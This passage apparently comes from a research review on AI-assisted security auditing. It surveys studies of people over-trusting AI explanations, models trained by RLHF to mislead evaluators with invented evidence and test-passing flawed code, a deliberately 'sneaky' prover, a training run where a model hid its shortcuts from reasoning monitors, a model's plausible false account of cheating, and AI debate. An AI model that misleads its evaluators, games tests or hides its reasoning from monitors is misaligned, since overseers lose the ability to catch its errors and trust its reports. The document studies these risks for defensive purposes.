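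Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model produced ten smaller questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. None asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct the mistake.

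### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Earlier experiments help explain why quotes and arguments affect people differently. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer LSAT questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants would gain little by simply following it. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

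On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. They mostly made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts. The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's chosen answer improved accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

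Highlighted words show what influenced the AI but don't settle whether a review is positive. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues used explanations that do settle the question. The AI named one of four exits, and the explanation was its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. The researchers varied how hard this was to notice:

| Explanation | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
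|---|---|
| Route drawn on a small or medium maze | No clear difference from the bare answer |
| Route drawn on a large maze | Less overreliance than with the bare answer |
| The same route in words ("left, up, right") | No clear difference from the bare answer |
| Route drawn in a new color after crossing a wall | No overreliance |

The written route contained the same information as the drawn one, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and it neither helped nor persuaded them. The color-change result comes from only 15 people, and the color change required a program that already had the location of the AI's mistake. But the result shows that people will reject an AI's answer when they can see the mistake at a glance.

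Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to verify the answer. Whether the AI used that sentence doesn't matter for this one decision, so on their view an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer.

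Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 earlier results. The explanation let people check the answer in only five, and those were also the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

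The fact-checking results only partly fit this account. Quotes gave people something to check, but every form of help slowed them down, so the evidence did not help by saving time. It may have led them to check more thoroughly.

Financial rewards also had different effects. In the maze study, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, and people still did worse with wrong verdicts and reasoning than without help. A reward can motivate people to trace a route through a maze, but it may not help when they have read a plausible argument and believe they have already checked.

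### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested an order similar to the one Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed that ingredient and left it off the list it displayed, so a careful reader could notice the omission.

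Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The researchers combined these three arrangements in their main analysis because they all aim to make people think before accepting advice.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
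| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Choice, wait or click first | 57% | 27% |

The delay more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people caught, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the delay. Choosing first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment doesn't show that recording one's own answer caused the improvement.

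People also tended to catch more of the AI's mistakes with the designs they rated lower. The WirelessCar developers' preference for reading the AI's review first may therefore be poor evidence of which order helps reviewers catch more errors.

### The same parts in a security audit

None of the code-scanning experiments showed programmers evidence without a verdict, so applying these findings to audits is an inference. The parts of a fact-check have fairly close counterparts in code:

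| Fact-check | Security audit | Example from the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Files the AI opened | The order page and the helper's file |
| Quotes | File, line and data flow, copied from the code | Line 31, the helper and line 42 |
| Reasoning | Argument about whether an attack would work | "Reaches the query without any check" |
| Verdict | Safe or unsafe, with a severity | "Unsafe, high severity" |

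A tool modeled on the evidence-only condition would show the reviewer the first two rows and hide the others until she had recorded her own verdict. If the AI had read the helper but misunderstood it, she would see the helper before reading the AI's claim that no check exists. If the AI had never opened the helper's file, the quotes wouldn't include the helper, but the list of opened files would show that the file was missing. SAFE's links to the code provide similar evidence, but they appear next to an explanation that presents the warning as real.

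Hiding the verdict is harder in an audit than in a fact-check. Jain's participants saw quotes for every sentence, whether or not the AI rated it accurate. A scanner normally shows only code it has flagged as unsafe, so reviewers can infer the verdict from seeing the code at all. To hide the verdict, the tool would also have to show some of the code it had cleared, in the same format.

Evidence also supports some verdicts better than others. Fok and Weld note that if a maze route crosses a wall, this proves only that the route fails, and the maze may still have an exit. They also expect that people asked which of three exits is closest would need to see the routes to all three. Likewise, quoting the helper shows only that one route to the shop's database is safe.

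When the AI says that code is safe, the case for evidence is stronger because accepting a wrong all-clear is worse than rejecting a right one. If it is ten times as bad, and reviewers respond as the fact-checkers did, the version with reasoning and verdicts is better only when at least about 97% of the AI's all-clears are right. The threshold would be 74% if the two mistakes were equally bad.

Confidence could also change which cases reviewers see. Microsoft's phishing agent closes every email it clears, whereas a system that sorted by confidence would send analysts any cleared email on which repeated runs disagreed. This might catch some missed attacks, but not those the AI confidently considers harmless. An attacker with access to the same model could also revise an email until every run cleared it. A team would therefore also need people to check a random sample of the confidently cleared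 emails, without telling them the AI's verdict.

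## AI critics, and models trained to convince their evaluators

Jain and colleagues varied which parts of an AI's output people saw. Developers can also change how the model writes that output. Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. This training can make wrong answers more convincing without making more of the answers right. Researchers have tried to counter this effect by training separate models to criticize the answers, and by rewarding models for answers that are easier to check.

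### How a rating becomes a reward

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it works as a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A person rates the answers or picks the best one.
3. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict such ratings, because having people rate every answer would cost too much.
4. The original model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the original model so that it writes more text like the answers that scored well.

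The training loop rewards true statements only if the raters can recognize them. Suppose a rater has two minutes to compare two justifications for the finding on line 42 of the online shop. In one, the model writes that the customer's text reaches the query "without any check". In the other, it writes that the text may reach the query unchecked, but that it hasn't opened the file called on line 31. The cautious version is more accurate and shows the reviewer where to look, but the confident one sounds more finished. If most raters prefer the confident version, the model learns to write "without any check" whether or not it has opened the file.

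In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between answers that are correct, answers that people approve of, and answers that the reward model scores highly. Training directly raises the reward model's scores. People's approval tends to rise too, because the reward model imitates their ratings, but the answers may not become more correct.

### More approval for answers that were no better

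Wen and colleagues ran the loop on two tasks and had people evaluate the results. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it once on ratings that people with no time limit gave to similar arguments, and once on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage.

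In the programming task, a model wrote short Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a public collection. This imitated the students, who mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program. The results of the two tests agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

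| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

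The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the ratings of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

The evaluators stayed careful after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning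 in general.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and had subtler logical errors. The model had invented evidence before training too, but now it invented evidence that people believed. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model had made up statistics to support it. The model also quoted real sentences from the passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotes.

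The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all the tests the students thought of. These programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students found them harder to read and relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the collection's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before training.

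Simple tests are a particularly poor check on security. Ordinary order numbers would never expose the flaw on line 42 of the online shop, so training that rewards a model for passing ordinary tests would not penalize that line. But the programs had no written arguments, so only the reading task shows the effect of training on justifications.

Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and three minutes is too short to read the whole passage. The study doesn't show how an experienced auditor with several hours would respond to a current model. But it suggests a risk for security companies that train a model on how often analysts accept its findings. This training would also reward approval, and a company could mistake a rising acceptance rate for an improvement in the product.

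Checking a few examples by hand may not reveal the problem either, because the developer can be misled as easily as the evaluators. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models the detector did little better than guessing.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

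If people miss errors in an answer, another model might point them out. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it with the same loop of ratings and rewards, but added a step that gave the raters some knowledge of the truth.

A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers asked contractors to choose ones that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Because the contractor already knew about the inserted bug, a critique that sounded thorough but missed it could not easily get a good rating.

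Adding known bugs to the training code seems to have mattered. Raters agreed with each other more about code with a known bug than about unmodified code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, although the judge in that comparison was GPT-4 rather than people.

In one case, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened files in a folder called `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT correctly identified this security flaw. It also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which greatly overstated a minor limitation.

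### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The comparison of all three used real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had noticed:

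| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons and preferred the joint critiques to the contractors' in 60%.

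The contractors improved the critic's list by deleting comments, but they left in enough false or trivial ones to do worse on that measure than people working alone. They rarely added comments of their own, which would fit the narrowed search that Tufano and colleagues suspected in code review. However, contractors without the critic also wrote few comments, so they may have had little to add.

A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each piece of code, the system searched through 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

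**total = predicted human rating + *w* × number of comments**

Increasing *w* produces longer critiques that catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best. In a security audit, it would depend on how much harm a missed flaw could do and how many false findings reviewers have time to check. Reviewers also have to be able to recognize the false findings, which is harder when a comment makes an obscure claim.

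Catching more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic needed more computing time, since they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each. This experiment is the closest to an auditor's decision because it measured correct choices rather than comments.

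McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found no problem. Nobody independently checked the lower ratings, so some readers may have believed in problems that didn't exist.

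AI critics have improved since 2024, judging by Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Nearly all of its latest findings about curl described real problems. Current tools can also search a whole project, whereas CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look at other files.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers would remove its incentive to persuade, but can make its reasoning unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. It got better at math, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether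 the solutions were valid.

The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human checker. The larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the deceptive role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it had to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training went in rounds:

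1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced both roles against the new verifier.
3. The prover's best deceptions became training examples for the next verifier.

For each solution, the system computed *V*, the amount by which the verifier's score exceeded the average for that problem and role. The reward for an above-average solution was:

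| Role | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +*V* | −*V* |
| Deceptive | −*V* | +*V* |

Solutions that scored below average received a fixed penalty of −1. A helpful prover therefore lost more reward the more persuasive its wrong solution was, the opposite of what happened to Wen and colleagues' models.

The verifier was meant to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every incorrect solution that an equally capable model could write. Kirchner and colleagues call these properties completeness and soundness. Real models can only approximate them, because nobody can test every possible deception.

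As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, even though the trained prover was considerably better at math. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

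People caught a fairly high share of the deceptive prover's errors, but that share fell in later rounds as the errors became subtler. In one example, a single step turned the problem's wording into the wrong equation. The result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, so it is weaker evidence than the result for the helpful prover. Still, a model that practices fooling a small verifier plausibly also gets better at fooling people in a hurry.

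Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to get a high score from the verifier, whether or not their answers were right. They counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Against verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round of verifier training. Against verifiers ten times larger, they failed after the initial round, within the training time allowed. An automated judge can accept persuasive errors, just as people can, but training against a deceptive model makes it harder to fool.

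When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at math, but people found its solutions hard to follow. When the verifier was extremely small, training was unstable. The researchers couldn't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused either problem.

The training method needs problems with known answers, which are rare in security audits. A developer can plant flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did, and reward a model for justifications that help a weaker checker find them. But realistic code that is known to be safe is much harder to find. Rewards for declaring code safe would often depend on someone's judgment that it is, so a convincing false all-clear could earn the same reward as a true one.

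Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by solving a problem in whatever way works best, then writing a separate solution for the reader. The reader would learn little from that solution about how the model had actually solved the problem.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought to look for cheating or other bad behavior. It could reveal more than a justification because the model uses it to solve the problem, not to convince a customer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call reading it a promising but fragile way to supervise AI, and ask developers to consider whether changes to training would make it less useful.

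A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Omitting something from the reasoning is different from being able to disguise the reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, even when told to change it. This is reassuring because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning would struggle to hide a plan there. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's.

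An accident at Google shows what can happen when training penalizes the reasoning itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that works only on the grader's tests. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. Three measures changed during training:

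- Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure is a fair estimate of how many shortcuts the model took, then it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number it mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen fewer admitted shortcuts and concluded that its behavior was improving.

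The penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and the second option still let it collect the reward for a high score. Most shortcuts remained visible at the end, and this was a single small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Google cites the incident as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

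Developers can leave the reasoning alone in this way, but they can't easily do the same with justifications, because people read and rate them as part of the answer. Suppose a security company's customers dislike sentences such as "I have not opened the helper's file", and the company penalizes them in training. The model could avoid the penalty by opening more files or by omitting such sentences, and omitting them is easier unless the training also checks which files the model opened. The justification would then look better to the reviewer but lack its most useful warning.

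Reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, finds that better-trained base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their reasoning, although neither ability is a direct measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

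Other training might reverse some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model's reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's approval, which removes one incentive to write whatever the monitor likes. They selected three models because earlier training had made the models' reasoning less revealing, and the method improved monitoring in all three. Reasoning can help a reader predict a model's verdict even when that verdict is wrong, so a security reviewer would still have to check the code.

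A model's false account of its work can make a reviewer distrust a correct warning. In November 2026, a researcher who posts as peralice tested Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks, and an automated grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. The model's description of its work was so plausible on a quick reading that the grader seemed to have a bug (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The researcher had to compare the description with the code to discover that the grader was right. The numbers in the description were slightly different from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did. The post doesn't establish whether training on approval produced the false description.

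## Arguments for both sides: debate between AI systems

CriticGPT comments on an answer once, and nobody defends the answer against its comments. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other to persuade a judge. A reviewer who reads arguments for and against a verdict might catch errors they would miss with a single justification. Experiments with human judges give this idea some support, but the questions were about stories, law, medicine, COVID-19 and new technologies, not security audits.

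### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
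4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training teaches each system whatever makes it more likely to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the point where the other seems weakest, so the judge only needs to settle the last point in dispute and doesn't have to compare every destination.

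In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can supervise. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a program that can only do quick checks. With a single argument, such a program can confirm answers that have a short, checkable proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, it can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took (the larger class PSPACE). They offer this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and human judges make mistakes.

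The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to establish whether the assumption is true for a given kind of question.

### Consultancy, and the early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer, much as an AI does when it justifies its verdict. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Their consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and argues equally hard either way. A real security tool normally argues for the answer it reached and is right more than half the time, so a debate that beats this kind of consultancy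 might not beat an ordinary justification.

The first experiments tested people on difficult questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues then let debates run longer and recruited skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software had verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

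Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between AI systems helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. Stronger AI consultants made judges less accurate, as one would expect if judges mostly followed the more persuasive argument. But debate seems to have helped largely because the judges couldn't see the text. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind overview, AI judges who had all the information did not do significantly better with a debate than when answering directly. A security reviewer is somewhere between these two cases, because she can open any file but doesn't have time to read them all.

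### Two arguments before a conversation with the AI

An AI that is usually right makes a more realistic test than one that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had 192 people each answer four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it and then gave a final answer. They had learned that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

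| | Read both arguments first | Did not | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% | 69% | 75% |

The overall difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < .001). With about 96 people in each group and one such question per person, a p-value that small implies a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues found no comparable loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

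Even with this help, people missed most of the model's errors. The model got 192 questions wrong across both groups, and people answered 72 of them (37.5%) correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. They would have fewer contradictions to notice if the model were more consistent.

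Recchia and colleagues also tested one-sided arguments, giving people more time to check them. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, after reading GPT-4's reasoned answer and spending about 20 minutes on online research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

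In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, showing people two full arguments for opposite verdicts did not mislead them as the one-sided version had, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy either.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19 claims

People who already hold an opinion may ignore arguments against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease, such as one about the effectiveness of homemade masks, were true. They then read either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or the arguments of a single GPT-4o consultant, and judged again. All the AI systems cited sources, and participants could question them over three rounds.

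The researchers report the consultancy results separately for consultants who supported or opposed the participant's first answer. Combining those figures shows what happened when the consultant was right and when it was wrong:

| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
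| Consultant wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The consultant moved people about equally far in either direction, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts. By the net-effect formula, its arguments would raise accuracy if it were right more than about 52% of the time. They would beat the debates if it were right more than about 70% of the time, assuming people responded the same way. Debate's reported advantage therefore depends heavily on the consultant being wrong in half the sessions.

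For all-clears, debate could still be the better choice with a much more accurate AI. If ten of a hundred all-clears were wrong and reviewers responded as these participants did, they would miss about six of the ten flaws after one-sided arguments and about three after debates. They would also reject about 12 more of the correct all-clears after debates. Debate would therefore be worthwhile if missing a flaw is more than about four times as bad as fixing harmless code. This estimate is rough because the claims an AI gets wrong may also be harder to debate, and people might accept one-sided arguments more readily if they knew the AI was usually right.

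Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and skeptical participants. Consultancy lowered it for the mainstream group, from 63.4% to about 56%, and seemed to raise it for the skeptics. Among the skeptics, the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Participants were overconfident after both formats, but less so after debates.

### A trial with newer models and unfamiliar topics

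The newest experiment used stronger debaters and topics on which few people have firm opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development. For example, one statement was that a European fusion laboratory had set a record for sustained fusion energy, and the other was that it had never sustained fusion at all. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for only one statement, or for both in three turns of up to 100 words per side.

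With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct answers among 92 people) to 57.6% (53 correct; p = .028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% (41 correct answers among 80 people) to 48.8% (39 correct), a change well within the range of chance.

The evidence that accuracy rose within the debate group is stronger than the evidence that debate beat consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, either by bad luck or because the false statements were appealing, so it had more room to improve. After reading, it was 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Its final accuracy wasn't clearly better than guessing either. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them.

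Groups did better when the researchers combined people's separate answers. With each answer weighted by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). If reviewers behave similarly, a security team that asks several people about one disputed finding should collect their verdicts before they discuss it.

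AI judges had mixed results with the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so the debates could do little except lead them to abandon correct answers.

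### When a critic helps a judge of code

A judge reviewing code can check the code itself as well as the arguments about it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, and no AI had to defend an answer that contradicted its own assessment.

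Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. It helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three code pairings. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarize the disagreement and did less checking of its own than it did without a critic.

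With so few pairings, another explanation is possible. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Either way, a single independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. For a security team, that would mean reading one justification and one objection, which takes much less time than a full debate.

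### The warning on line 42, argued from both sides

Suppose the reviewer of the online shop asks one AI to argue that the warning on line 42 is real and another to argue that it is a false alarm. She can look at the code after every turn.

| Turn | Claim | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | The customer's text reaches the query without any check | She would have to read everything between the web request and line 42 |
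| Defender | Line 31 sends the text to a helper that rejects anything but digits | She opens the helper and finds that this is true |
| Accuser | The page for returns runs the same query and never calls the helper | She opens that page and finds that this is also true |
| Defender | Only employees can open the returns page, so no attacker will reach it | The code shows who may log in, but not whether an attacker could get a password |

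Debate works best in the two middle turns, where each debater narrows a broad claim to one place in the code and the reviewer settles it in minutes. If she had read only the defender's first argument, she would have found the helper, confirmed that it worked and closed a warning about a real flaw.

She can't settle the last turn this way, because it is about the threat model, not the code. As with the cookie report that depended on a stolen key, someone has to judge how likely the theft is. More rounds of argument may make one side sound better without giving her anything new to check. The company could avoid the dispute by writing down in advance whether its software has to stay secure when an employee's password is stolen.

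The debate also fails if the accuser never finds the returns page. The exchange would then end with the helper's argument, and the reviewer might dismiss the warning more confidently than after a single justification, because an opponent had tried and failed to refute that argument. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they are likely to overlook the same page.

Debate may be more useful for checking a claim that a system is safe than for checking a warning, because it gives one AI a reason to look for a counterexample. If that AI names an unsafe route to the database, for example, the reviewer has to check only that route. If it names none, how much the reviewer has learned depends on how well the AI searched.

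### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also defend a false answer with an argument so long that its opponent can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They discovered how widespread it was by having people debate physics questions under increasingly strict rules. They had found remedies for several other tricks. For example, to catch a debater who used an ambiguous phrase and later changed its meaning, they allowed questions to a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. They found no remedy for long arguments with a hidden flaw.

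Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. The honest debater says that the number has factors, and cites a mathematical test that proves this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could probably see through this case, but they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they were studying.

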